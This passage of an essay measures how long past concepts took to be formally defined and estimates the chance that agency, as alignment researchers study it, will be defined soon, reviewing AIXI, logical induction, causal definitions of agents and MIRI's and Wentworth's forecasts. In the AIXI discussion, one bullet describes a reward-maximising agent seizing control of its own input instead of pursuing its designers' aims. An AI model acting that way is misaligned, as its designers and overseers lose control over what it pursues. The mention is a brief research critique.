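3. No smaller part of X = x satisfies the first two conditions. (Without this, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would be a cause of a fire.)

To apply the definition, we need variables for who throws and for whose rock hits. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit first. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit, so the bottle would still have broken. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit, and the second condition allows us to hold that fact fixed. With it fixed, the bottle doesn't break if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw doesn't qualify whichever facts we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

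The result depends on the choice of variables. If the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, it treats Suzy and Billy alike, so no definition could tell them apart. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, accept that their definition only establishes causes relative to a model, and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because people should be arguing about which model is better. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), which Halpern co-wrote, raises the question of what makes a model appropriate.

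The successive definitions also give different answers. Suppose lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. The match is a cause of the fire under the 2001 definition, but only part of a cause under the 2015 definition, where the whole cause is the match and the lightning together. Halpern wrote that he would have liked to prove one version right, but that he knew of no convincing way to argue this and could only hope to show that a definition was useful. Turing had an argument for why his definition left nothing out, and nobody has a comparable argument for a definition of causation. By 2021 dozens of papers had proposed improvements to Pearl's account, according to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), which compares twelve definitions and recommends one that differs from Halpern's.

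Researchers are still revising the theory. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the definition of an actual cause from Pearl's equations to Lewis's possible worlds. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) still starts from the 2015 version, which suggests that version has become a common reference point.

The more general theory is also unsettled. In *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023) wrote that there was still no universally agreed set of axioms for causality. They proposed adding to Kolmogorov's axioms of probability a rule, for every set of variables, that gives the new probabilities when someone fixes their values. These rules must satisfy two axioms: fixing no variables leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a fixed variable has the value it was given. Unlike Pearl's usual models, this allows causal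 cycles, as when price and supply affect each other.

In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) question whether counterfactuals should be defined through interventions at all. Suppose a student skipped a revision class and failed her exam. We can ask whether she would have passed if someone had forced her to attend, or whether she would have passed in a world where she was observed to attend, perhaps because she was more diligent there. Park, Yang and Icard treat these as separate questions and build a theory in which the second needs no intervention. They point out that earlier theories that dealt with the second question still relied on causal models designed for interventions.

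### Dates for an unfinished case

The long interval starts with Hume in 1739 because Lewis and the other modern theorists were replying to him, although Aristotle had written about causes more than two thousand years earlier. The first general working method for finding causes was the randomised experiment of the 1920s, although people had found causes by simpler trials for much longer.

If there is an accepted formalism, the best candidate is the theory in Pearl's book *Causality* (2000), which covers both interventions and statements about what would have happened had things been different. The long interval, counted from 1739, is then 261 years. It could arguably end in 1995 instead, when Pearl's paper defined interventions in the same way, which would make it 256 years.

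The short interval is 44 years if it starts with Reichenbach in 1956. That starting point is debatable because he offered a definition and did not exactly demand one. Russell complained in 1912 that the existing definitions were useless, but he wanted philosophers to give up the word "cause". Starting with him would double the interval to 88 years.

Some people would say that the effort to make causation precise is unfinished. Economists and computer scientists learn different frameworks, so general adoption is incomplete, and some of the researchers who know the subject best say that it has no agreed axioms. On that view, the effort has so far taken 287 years since Hume and 70 since Reichenbach.

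The disagreement is partly about what question a definition of causation should answer. Halpern and his co-author pointed out in 2011 that philosophers had concentrated almost entirely on actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another, while Pearl regarded it as a specialised side topic. The concept is exact for an epidemiologist who wants to know whether a treatment works, and she can use theorems to work out what to measure. Some alignment researchers have since used causal diagrams to define agents. But a judge who wants to know whether the treatment killed a particular patient still has to choose among definitions that can give different answers.

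## What the four histories show when measured the same way

Here are the dates of the five markers in each history, with the two intervals that follow from them.

| | Calculus | Probability | Computability | Causation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First systematic treatment | 1666 | 1654 | 1679 | 1739 |
| First working method | 1666 | 1654 | about 300 BC | 1920s |
| First public demand for a definition | 1784 | 1900 | 1928 | 1956 |
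| Accepted formalism | 1872 | 1933 | 1936 | 2000 |
| General adoption | by 1908 | about 1953 | about 1950 | incomplete |
| Long interval (years) | 206 | 279 | 257 | 261 |
| Short interval (years) | 88 | 33 | 8 | 44 |

From the first public demand for a definition, logicians took eight years to define computation, and mathematicians took eleven times as long to define the limit. From the first systematic treatment, however, computability took longer than calculus and about as long as causation. Hilbert and Ackermann posed their problem 249 years after Leibniz, the longest delay in the table between a first systematic treatment and a public demand. Across the four histories, 830 of the 1,003 years passed before anyone publicly asked for a definition.

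The long intervals are very similar, but this may not mean much. All four start between 1654 and 1739, when European scholars were founding much of modern mathematics and philosophy. Three of them end between 1872 and 1936, when mathematicians were trying to make their whole subject exact. Any interval that starts in the first period and ends in the second must last between one and three centuries. Computability's long interval is also similar to the others only if we count from Leibniz. If we count from Frege's logic of 1879, it is only 57 years, and computability is again by far the fastest case.

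### A chance per year

The simplest way to turn these intervals into a forecast is to assume that an unfinished explication has the same chance of being finished in every year. A concept that has waited 80 years is then no closer to a definition than one that has waited two. We can estimate the yearly chance, the completion rate r, by dividing the number of successes by the total number of years waited. For the short intervals this gives

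r = 4 / (88 + 33 + 8 + 44) = 4/173 ≈ 0.023

or 2.3% a year. Rocke (2024), in *Basic Quantities and Models*, derives the rule in a lecture on waiting times. The likelihood of a wait that ended after t years is r·e^(−rt), and the likelihood of a wait that has lasted u years without ending is e^(−ru). To find the rate that makes all the observed waits together most likely, we multiply these likelihoods and take the logarithm. With m finished cases and a total of W years waited, the result is

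m ln r − rW

This is largest when m/r = W, so the best estimate is r = m/W.

The chance of success within t years is not simply r times t, because a concept can be defined only once. If the chance of failure in one year is 1 − r, the chance of failing for ten years in a row is (1 − r)¹⁰, which is about 0.79 for r = 0.023. Success can come at any time in a year, so we can cut each year into n parts with a chance of r/n in each. As n grows, the chance of failing throughout t years approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of success within t years is therefore

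1 − e^(−rt)

For the short intervals, the chance is 11% within five years and 21% within ten. For the long intervals, the rate is 4/1003, or 0.4% a year, and the chance is 2% within five years and 4% within ten. The next table also gives the results if calculus is counted as finished with Cauchy in 1821 instead of in 1872, and if causation is counted as still unfinished in 2026.

| What we count | Successes | Years waited | Rate per year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
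| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short intervals | 4 | 173 | 2.3% | 11% | 21% |
| Short, calculus ending in 1821 | 4 | 122 | 3.3% | 15% | 28% |
| Short, causation unfinished | 3 | 199 | 1.5% | 7% | 14% |
| Long intervals | 4 | 1,003 | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |
| Long, calculus ending in 1821 | 4 | 952 | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |
| Long, causation unfinished | 3 | 1,029 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |

The short intervals depend a good deal on the choice of dates. If we start them from the earliest complaint in each history (Berkeley in 1734, Bertrand in 1889, Hilbert's Zurich lecture in 1917 and Russell in 1912) and treat causation as unfinished, we have three successes in 315 years, and the chance of success within ten years is 9%.

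Four cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, even if everyone agreed on the dates. Rocke gives the variance of the estimate as roughly r²/m, where r is the rate and m is the number of successes, so with four successes the standard error is about half the estimate. An exact calculation for this model gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 5.1% a year, or a 6% to 40% chance of success within ten years.

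The short intervals vary about as much as a constant chance of success predicts, but the long ones vary much less. At 0.4% a year, a third of all waits should end within 100 years and a fifth should last more than 400, yet all four long intervals lie between 206 and 279 years. The chance of success was probably close to zero for most of that time and much higher towards the end. The 0.4% rate averages over both periods, so it is likely to be too low for a concept that people are already trying to define.

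### Unfinished cases

The rate from the short intervals errs in the opposite direction. It is too high because the table includes only concepts that somebody eventually defined, or came close to defining, and leaves out those that are still vague. This is like estimating how long people wait for a bus by asking only the passengers on board.

Statisticians call an unfinished case censored. Rodríguez explains in *Censoring and The Likelihood Function* that we know only that the wait is longer than the time observed so far. In the formula for the completion rate, an unfinished case adds years to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. If we added two concepts for which people had each demanded a definition for 100 years without getting one, the rate would fall to 4/373, or 1.1% a year. The chance of success would then be 5% within five years and 10% within ten, about half what it was without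 those two cases.

It is hard to say which unfinished cases belong on the list. Two candidates are life, which biologists still disagree about how to define, and justice. The characters in Plato's *Republic* were looking for a definition of justice about 2,400 years ago, and adding that case alone would reduce the rate to less than 0.2% a year. We can't be sure whether a concept that still lacks an exact definition will ever have one, so we can't confidently exclude justice on the grounds that it never will. In 1800 nobody could have been sure that probability would get one.

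The sample may also be biased in the other direction, because a concept that people define soon after noticing it is vague never becomes a famous puzzle, and nobody writes its history. For example, astronomers defined "planet" seven years after the 1999 dispute. Including that case would raise the rate to 5/180, or 2.8%, though voting on which objects to call planets was easier than the work of Kolmogorov or Turing.

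### Counting people instead of years

The figures may also be too low, because there were fewer researchers in the past and they communicated more slowly. Bolzano's definition of continuity went almost unread for more than forty years. Mathematicians also had to invent the real numbers and measure theory, which anyone working on a definition today can look up. But a concept that is still vague may need a tool that nobody has invented yet, as probability needed measure theory in 1850.

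One way to allow for the smaller numbers is to give early years less weight. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson considers how much the failures of earlier centuries should count when forecasting AI. One of his methods weights each year by the number of people alive in it, assuming that twice as many people make twice as much progress. The nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 then count as only 168 modern years.

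We can adjust the four histories for population in the same way, using a curve that Hisano and Sornette (2012) fitted to world population in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. The 1,003 years of the long intervals are equivalent to about 130 years at today's population of about 8.3 billion, and the 206 years of calculus to 17. This raises the completion rate for the long intervals from 0.4% to about 3% a year. The 173 years of the short intervals become about 41, which gives a rate of nearly 10% a year.

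These rates are hard to believe, because the number of people alive says little about how many of them are working on a particular definition. It would be better to count researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one person working full time for a year. Nobody kept such records, so what follows is guesswork based on the names in two of the histories:

- **Calculus, 1784 to 1872.** Nine people did most of the work that mattered: Lagrange, Lhuilier, Bolzano, Cauchy, Abel, Weierstrass, Heine, Cantor and Dedekind. If each spent the equivalent of three full years on foundations, that makes 27 researcher-years. Doubling it to allow for everyone else gives 54.
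- **Computability, 1928 to 1936.** Seven people did most of the work: Church, Kleene, Rosser, Gödel, Herbrand, Turing and Post. At two years each, doubled in the same way, the total is 28.

On these guesses, calculus took eleven times as many calendar years as computability but only about twice as many researcher-years. Computability had an average of three or four people working on it, while the foundations of calculus had the equivalent of one person working a little over half the time. Either total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which could eliminate the twofold difference or bring it much closer to elevenfold.

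The totals come to one definition for every 41 researcher-years. Extrapolating from that rate is far too optimistic. It would give ten people working full time a 22% chance of success within a year, and a hundred people a 91% chance. One reason this is too optimistic is that researchers can duplicate one another's work, as Church, Turing and Post did to a large extent on computability. If a hundred logicians had worked on the problem in 1935, most of the extra ones would probably have repeated what the others were doing.

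To account for diminishing returns, Davidson assumes that each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far has the same chance of success. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then gives the same chance as going from 1,000 to 2,000, since each doubling consists of about 70 increases of 1%. If a field grows by the same percentage every year, the total eventually does too, and every calendar year brings the same chance. A constant yearly rate is therefore a reasonable first approximation for a steadily growing field, even though later years contain more work. If a field suddenly grew tenfold, the yearly chance would rise for a while, but by much less than a simple count of researcher-years predicts.

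### A larger sample

Nobody has compiled a long list of definitions with their waiting times, but several people have done so for mathematical conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved. In 2014, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed each one and when, if ever, they resolved it. It checked the list again in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020) reports the results.

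AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for including unfinished cases. Suppose mathematicians proved one conjecture after 10 years and another after 40, while a third has been open for 20 years and a fourth for 60. At 10 years, one of the four was proved, so three quarters remained open. The third has been open for only 20 years, so only two conjectures can be counted at 40 years. One was proved then, so half of those two remained open. The estimated share still open after 40 years is 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8. If we had looked only at the two proved conjectures, we would have concluded that none stays open for longer than 40 years.

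The share of real conjectures still open fell along a curve close to e^(−rt), with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, about 0.6% a year, an open conjecture has about a 3% chance of being resolved within five years and 6% within ten. Bergal warns that the sample may be biased in several ways. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone proved it, and conjectures may become famous because they are hard. The last hundred years of the curve also rest on few data points.

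Hisano and Sornette used an earlier version of the Wikipedia list, with 60 solved conjectures and 84 open ones. They simulated conjectures appearing at a rate that grew by 2% a year, roughly in line with the world's population, and gave each a random waiting time until it was solved. A completion rate of 1% a year matched the real list best. They set aside waits of less than 20 years because they suspected that the list left out many conjectures that were proved quickly. Other distributions of waiting times fitted almost as well, and they concluded that growth in the number of mathematicians makes the true distribution hard to identify.

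Their paper responded to a *New Scientist* article that had used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle the "P versus NP" problem by 2024. (The problem asks whether a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one.) Hisano and Sornette criticised the sample, but still estimated the chance at 41%. That is the chance of success over 53 years at 1% a year, counting from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. If the chance is the same every year, only the remaining 12 count, and the chance of success over those years is 11%. Hisano and Sornette said they had also allowed for a growing number of mathematicians, but they did not show how. By the end of 2024 nobody had settled the problem.

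The conjectures also show how much leaving out failures can matter. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. Twelve of them, including the Poincaré conjecture (98 years), the Mordell conjecture (61) and the epsilon conjecture (3), took 384 years in total to prove. Dividing 12 by 384 gives 3.1% a year, about five times the rate that AI Impacts found when it counted open conjectures too. The lists differ in other ways, so leaving out open conjectures does not explain all of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that adding two imaginary failures to the calculation for definitions, which only halved the rate, was not an extreme assumption.

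A test of such rates is under way. In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2023) listed 206 conjectures and predicted how many mathematicians would resolve. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a conjecture that has been open for n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of being resolved in the next year. Unlike a constant rate, the rule treats each year without a resolution as evidence that the problem is hard. It gives new problems a 50% chance of being resolved in their first year, which is too high. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out this flaw in the case of AI. Sempere's 90% range for the whole list was 23 to 40 solutions in ten years. At the rate AI Impacts found, we would expect about 12.

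When he posted the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum as NunoSempere, one commenter objected that the 206 conjectures are not 206 separate tests, because whatever speeds up work on one is likely to speed up work on the others. Such a shared speedup may be happening now. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), counted 685 open problems on it at the end of October 2025. By October 2026, according to Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, there were 645, although the list had grown by 116 problems. So at least 40 of them, or 6%, closed in about a year, ten times the yearly rate for AI Impacts' conjectures. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes amateurs who joined the effort in the autumn of 2025, one of them encouraged partly by how capable language models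 were becoming. But many of these problems had received little attention. According to Sawhney and Sellke, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one.

### How far conjectures resemble definitions

The wait for a proof starts when someone states a conjecture, so it corresponds to the short interval for a definition. In both cases a few theorists are working on a question that others know about. Davidson had better data on conjectures than on any of the other groups of past cases he used to forecast AI, but he considered them the least informative because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building a machine. Finding a definition is more like proving a theorem than building a machine is, but there are still important differences.

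A conjecture is already exact, and mathematicians agree that a correct proof or disproof would settle it. People who want a definition must first work out what they want it to do, and then persuade others that their definition does it. In 1934 Gödel rejected a definition of computability that was equivalent to the one he later accepted. Such disagreements can keep a concept unfinished for decades after someone has published a good definition.

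People looking for a definition can change the problem they are solving. If a vague concept has several adequate replacements, they need to find only one, and they can leave out the parts that are too difficult, as Kolmogorov and Pearl both did. A mathematician who proves a weaker statement, by contrast, has not proved the conjecture. This freedom is probably one reason the rate for definitions, 1.1% a year even with two unfinished cases added, is slightly above the 0.6% to 1% for conjectures.

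A rate of about 1% a year therefore seems easier to defend than the 2.3% that comes from the four successes alone. It implies a chance of about 5% within five years and 10% within ten. But the agreement with the conjectures supports this rate only weakly, because the number of unfinished cases was arbitrary, and a list that included every concept people have failed to define might give a much lower rate.

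## Work on agency, 1926 to 2026, and what its researchers predicted

Agency is missing from the table of dates because people disagree about whether anyone has defined it. An agent believes things, wants things and acts on both. Over the last hundred years, people have published exact theories of belief, desire and action, and of how they fit together, but each theory leaves something out. Agency's position on the five markers depends on how much a definition may leave out.

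### Beliefs, values and choices

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability", which appeared in 1931, a year after his death. He wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something by looking at what she would choose. His method has three steps:

1. Find an event that she doesn't care about in itself, such as the fall of a coin, and that she thinks as likely as not. The coin will do if she prefers A to B but doesn't mind whether she gets A on heads and B on tails or the other way round.
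2. Use the coin to compare differences in value. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D. With enough comparisons of this kind we can put all outcomes on one scale.
3. Use the scale to measure belief. Suppose a trip to the sea is worth 10 to her, the cinema 7 and staying at home 0. If she is indifferent between the cinema and a gamble that gives her the trip if tomorrow is dry and leaves her at home otherwise, she believes to degree 0.7 that tomorrow will be dry.

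Ramsey added that if a person's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, a cunning bookmaker could offer her bets that she would accept and that would together lose her money whatever happened.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and concentrated on preferences between lotteries. In the form that textbooks now use, their theory makes four assumptions about a person:

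- She can compare any two lotteries.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the lottery is identical.

It follows that each outcome has a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

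The American statistician Leonard Savage combined the two theories in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from a person's preferences between acts, each of which has a definite consequence in every possible state of the world. From seven assumptions about these preferences, he derived both her probabilities for the states and her utilities for the consequences. An observer could therefore work out what she believes and wants from her choices alone.

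A person who strictly followed Savage's theory would have to choose a single plan for her whole life, covering every state the world might be in. Savage called this ridiculous. He proposed applying the theory to "small worlds", simplified problems with few states, but admitted he could not give a rule for choosing them.

### Programs as possible worlds

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published AIXI, an ideal agent that treats every environment a computer program could produce as possible, so no one has to choose a small world for it. Hutter built on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on predicting sequences of symbols. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, credit Solomonoff with answering three questions that expected utility alone leaves open: which worlds are possible (all the computable ones), how likely each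 is (the simpler, the likelier) and how to score the predictor (by whether it gets the next symbol right). Hutter let the agent act as well as predict, and scored it by the reward it collects.

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg used the same idea to define the intelligence of any agent:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over all computable environments. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit program 1/1024, so doing well in the first counts 128 times as much. AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run it, because the computer would have to know which programs run forever without producing anything, which Turing showed no computer can do for every program.

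Soares and Fallenstein wrote their paper as a research agenda for MIRI. They regarded Legg and Hutter's measure as the type of definition they were looking for, but found three things missing from it:

- AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it. A real agent is part of the world that computes it, so it should only consider worlds that contain it, and nobody knew how to specify those.
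- AIXI's reward depends on what it observes. An agent with a high score would probably find a way to seize control of its own input instead of changing the world as its designers intended.
- People want things like money or diamonds, whereas the environments are computer programs. If we told an agent to make diamonds, it would have to find the carbon atoms in a program that might be simulating quantum physics.

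Soares and Fallenstein explained what they wanted with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no position dictates a single next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the tree of all possible continuations. The full tree is far too large to build, but it makes clear what practical chess programs are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody had yet described the problem of acting in the real world in that way.

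### Agents inside the world

Savage's agent and AIXI work out all the consequences of what they know, however much computation that takes. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a theory of belief for reasoners who can't. It treats beliefs as prices in a market for claims such as "the trillionth digit of π is 7", each of which pays a dollar if someone proves it. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Prices for claims like this one, about digits that nobody has had time to compute, should settle near ten cents, since otherwise a simple trader could profit by repeatedly betting against them. The theory covers belief but not action, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

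Abram Demski and Garrabrant set out the remaining problems in *Embedded Agency* (2018). In one, an agent that knows its own program chooses between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note by searching for proofs of what would follow from each choice. Suppose it finds a proof that it will take the five. Then "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, because in logic a conditional whose first half is false is always true. The agent therefore takes the five, which makes the proof correct. This problem does not arise in Ramsey's and Savage's theories, because the agent's choice is not one of the facts it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* groups many such problems but does not define an agent.

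In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a definition that uses Pearl's causal diagrams. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. To apply the definition, we add a variable to the diagram for each mechanism and find out which mechanisms change in response to others. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that designed it is an agent. Similarly, training would have produced a different neural network if the environment had been different, but the finished network may not adapt, and then only the training process counts as an agent.

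That conclusion is exact but awkward for anyone worried about what a finished network might do. The definition also depends on which variables someone chooses, as does Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, and his collaborator David Lorell work on how to choose the variables. They want to know which features of the world any capable mind would use as concepts. Wentworth's example in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) is a box of gas. The molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their motion soon grows until only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume can be predicted. A human and a superintelligence would both have to describe the gas by those quantities.

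Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents make this idea exact. Let X and Y be two parts of a system. A variable L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know L, X gives us no further information about Y.
- **Redundancy:** we can work out L from X alone, and also from Y alone.

For example, let X and Y each be a thousand tosses of the same bent coin, and let L be the coin's bias. If we know the bias, the first thousand tosses don't help us predict the second thousand, and either set alone is enough to estimate the bias to within two or three percentage points. The conditions hold only approximately here, which the theory allows.

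Suppose another mind uses some other variable M that also satisfies the mediation condition. Given M, X and Y are independent, so anything calculated from X is independent of anything calculated from Y. But we can calculate L from either, so given M, L is independent of itself, which is possible only if M determines L. Two minds that each use a natural latent can therefore translate between their concepts. The theorem is about concepts, though, not goals or actions.

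### Does expected utility already settle the matter?

The search arguably ended in 1954 with Savage's book. Economists and statisticians treat expected utility as the standard account of rational choice. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines a rational agent as one that chooses the action it expects to maximise its measure of performance. The theory is exact and simple, and economists have derived much of game theory and finance from it, so it does well on three of Carnap's criteria. If Savage's book contains the accepted formalism, the long interval for agency is the 28 years from Ramsey to Savage, far shorter than for any of the other four concepts.

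The objection concerns Carnap's remaining criterion, similarity to the old concept. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published choices like these:

- £1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of £1 million, or a 10% chance of £5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first case and the chance of £5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u(£1m) is greater than 0.10 × u(£5m), and the second implies the opposite, so no utilities for the prizes can fit both choices. Savage himself made these choices when Allais questioned him, and later decided he had made a mistake.

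A defender can reply that the regret of losing a sure million is itself an outcome, and that including it removes the contradiction. But if utilities may depend on anything, everything maximises expected utility. A rock does so if we assign a utility of 1 to its lying exactly where it lies and 0 to anything else. The theory doesn't restrict what utilities can depend on, so it excludes many ordinary people or includes rocks according to what we allow. It was designed to tell someone who is already an agent how to choose, whereas alignment researchers have a system and want to know whether it has goals and what they are.

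Wentworth tested the usual definition of an agent, a system well described as maximising some expected utility, on the bacterium *E. coli*. *E. coli* swims towards food, and biologists have fitted equations to the chemistry that controls its swimming. As he recalls in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he searched those equations for a simple probabilistic model of the world that the bacterium might be using. The calculation was extremely unstable, because too many different models fitted about equally well. He concluded that the definition leaves out conditions that people take for granted when they call something an agent. One may be that the variables in an agent's model must correspond to things in its surroundings.

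On this evidence, expected utility is the accepted formalism for rational choice but not for agency. Causation is in a similar position, since scientists have an exact definition of an intervention but not of the cause of a particular fire. Alignment researchers need a formalism for agency, so it makes sense to count agency among the unfinished cases.

### When did the wait begin?

The long interval should start in 1926, because Ramsey was the first to treat belief, value and choice together, and Soares and Fallenstein begin from the same theory. It could start in 1944 instead, because von Neumann and Morgenstern founded a field and hardly anyone used Ramsey's paper before the 1950s. But general adoption is a separate marker, so Ramsey's lack of readers doesn't matter here. One could even start in 1738, when the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gambler should average the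 usefulness of the money he might win, not the amount. The wait would then be 288 years so far, similar to the other long intervals, but Bernoulli was writing about wealth, not agents in general.

The first working method was probably dynamic programming, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It finds the best sequence of actions by reasoning backwards from the end, much as Pascal did with the unfinished game.

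Most people in alignment would start the short interval in 2014, because Soares and Fallenstein asked in print that year how to formalise an agent that is part of the world it acts on. But computer scientists had already complained that they used the word "agent" without an agreed meaning, and Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed a definition in their 1996 paper "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" Ramsey could also count as a starting point, since he wrote that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until somebody specifies how to measure it. However, he was asking about belief, not about which things are agents.

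The next table gives the completion rate when agency is added to the four short intervals as an unfinished case. Without agency, the rate was 2.3% a year. The last column uses Laplace's rule, which Sempere applied to conjectures. Under this rule, the chance of solving a problem falls the longer it stays open.

| Start of the wait | Years by 2026 | Completion rate with agency included | Chance next year by Laplace's rule |
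| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1926 (Ramsey) | 100 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 1944 (von Neumann and Morgenstern) | 82 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1996 (Franklin and Graesser) | 30 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 2014 (Soares and Fallenstein) | 12 | 2.2% | 7.1% |

If the chance is the same every year, the starting date barely changes the rate. Under Laplace's rule, though, the chance is seven times as high with the latest start as with the earliest. That rule is too optimistic about new problems, and agency was hardly new in 2014.

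### MIRI's forecasts

According to MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation was working on alignment. From 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in risks from AI. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are.

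The 2014 agenda contained no forecast. Soares and Fallenstein expected their research to make AI safer whether powerful systems were ten years away or a hundred. Logical induction followed within two years and remains one of the programme's best-known results.

By 2018 MIRI had a second programme, which Nate Soares described as building software, much of it in Haskell, to test ideas about agents. The researchers hoped to replace gradient descent with a method of optimisation that people could understand from the start. MIRI kept the technical details secret. Soares thought that good engineers could speed up this work, whereas the older programme had needed a rare kind of mathematician. With such engineers, he wrote, it was "very possible" to resolve enough confusion before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

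In December 2020 he wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. His confidence in the new approach had lasted two years, though "very possible" is too vague to score as a prediction, and an ambitious project can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the later research push the right bet but said that it produced "(essentially) nothing". The same employee considered the earlier agent foundations work a clear success because researchers elsewhere took up many of its ideas.

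In January 2024 MIRI made policy its priority, aiming for an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. It continued some research but had become more pessimistic that technical work would succeed in time. Later that year it parted ways with its agent foundations team. A staff member commented on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter that the leadership did not have enough hope in the team's work to keep supporting it, but that it was good the work existed. A network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received relatively little.

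At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, its own included, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". Recent items on MIRI's website include a news service about AI and a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance. Nothing MIRI has published suggests it has returned to its optimism of 2018.

### Wentworth's forecasts

Wentworth's forecasts are easier to check than MIRI's because he attached numbers to them and reviewed them every December. His *The Plan* (2021) proposed first sorting out "our fundamental confusions about agency" and then building an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although his median forecast put AGI only 10 to 15 years away. He expected the field to have a workable paradigm, a shared set of questions and tools, in about five years.

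Wentworth gave two reasons for expecting to move faster than MIRI had. MIRI chose its mathematics with the aim of designing a safe AI, while he wanted to understand agents of every kind, including bacteria, cats and markets, so he could check his theories against systems that already exist. In his example, MIRI's researchers studied agents that copy themselves by asking what one formal proof system can prove about its successor, whereas he would have treated the problem as a first model of evolution, which biologists could test. He also expected the study of abstraction to produce a measuring instrument that would do for concepts what the thermometer did for heat. Carnap's remarks about temperature only partly support this hope, since he thought the laws mattered more than the thermometer.

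If "about five years" was a median, it implies a completion rate of about 14% a year (ln 2 / 5 = 0.139), 14 times the 1% a year that the histories and the conjectures suggest. The comparison is a little unfair, because Wentworth was predicting a paradigm he could use himself and left open whether anyone else would adopt it.

A year later he was slightly more optimistic. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth wrote that in 2021 he had privately estimated the whole plan would take eight years, three for the core concepts of agent foundations and five for making the theory work in practice. He thought he was on schedule or a little ahead. He also gave a 40% chance that within one or two years alignment researchers would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. In his own experiments, he had extracted meaningful features from a small image-generating network, but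 the same ideas had basically failed on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of black and white squares.

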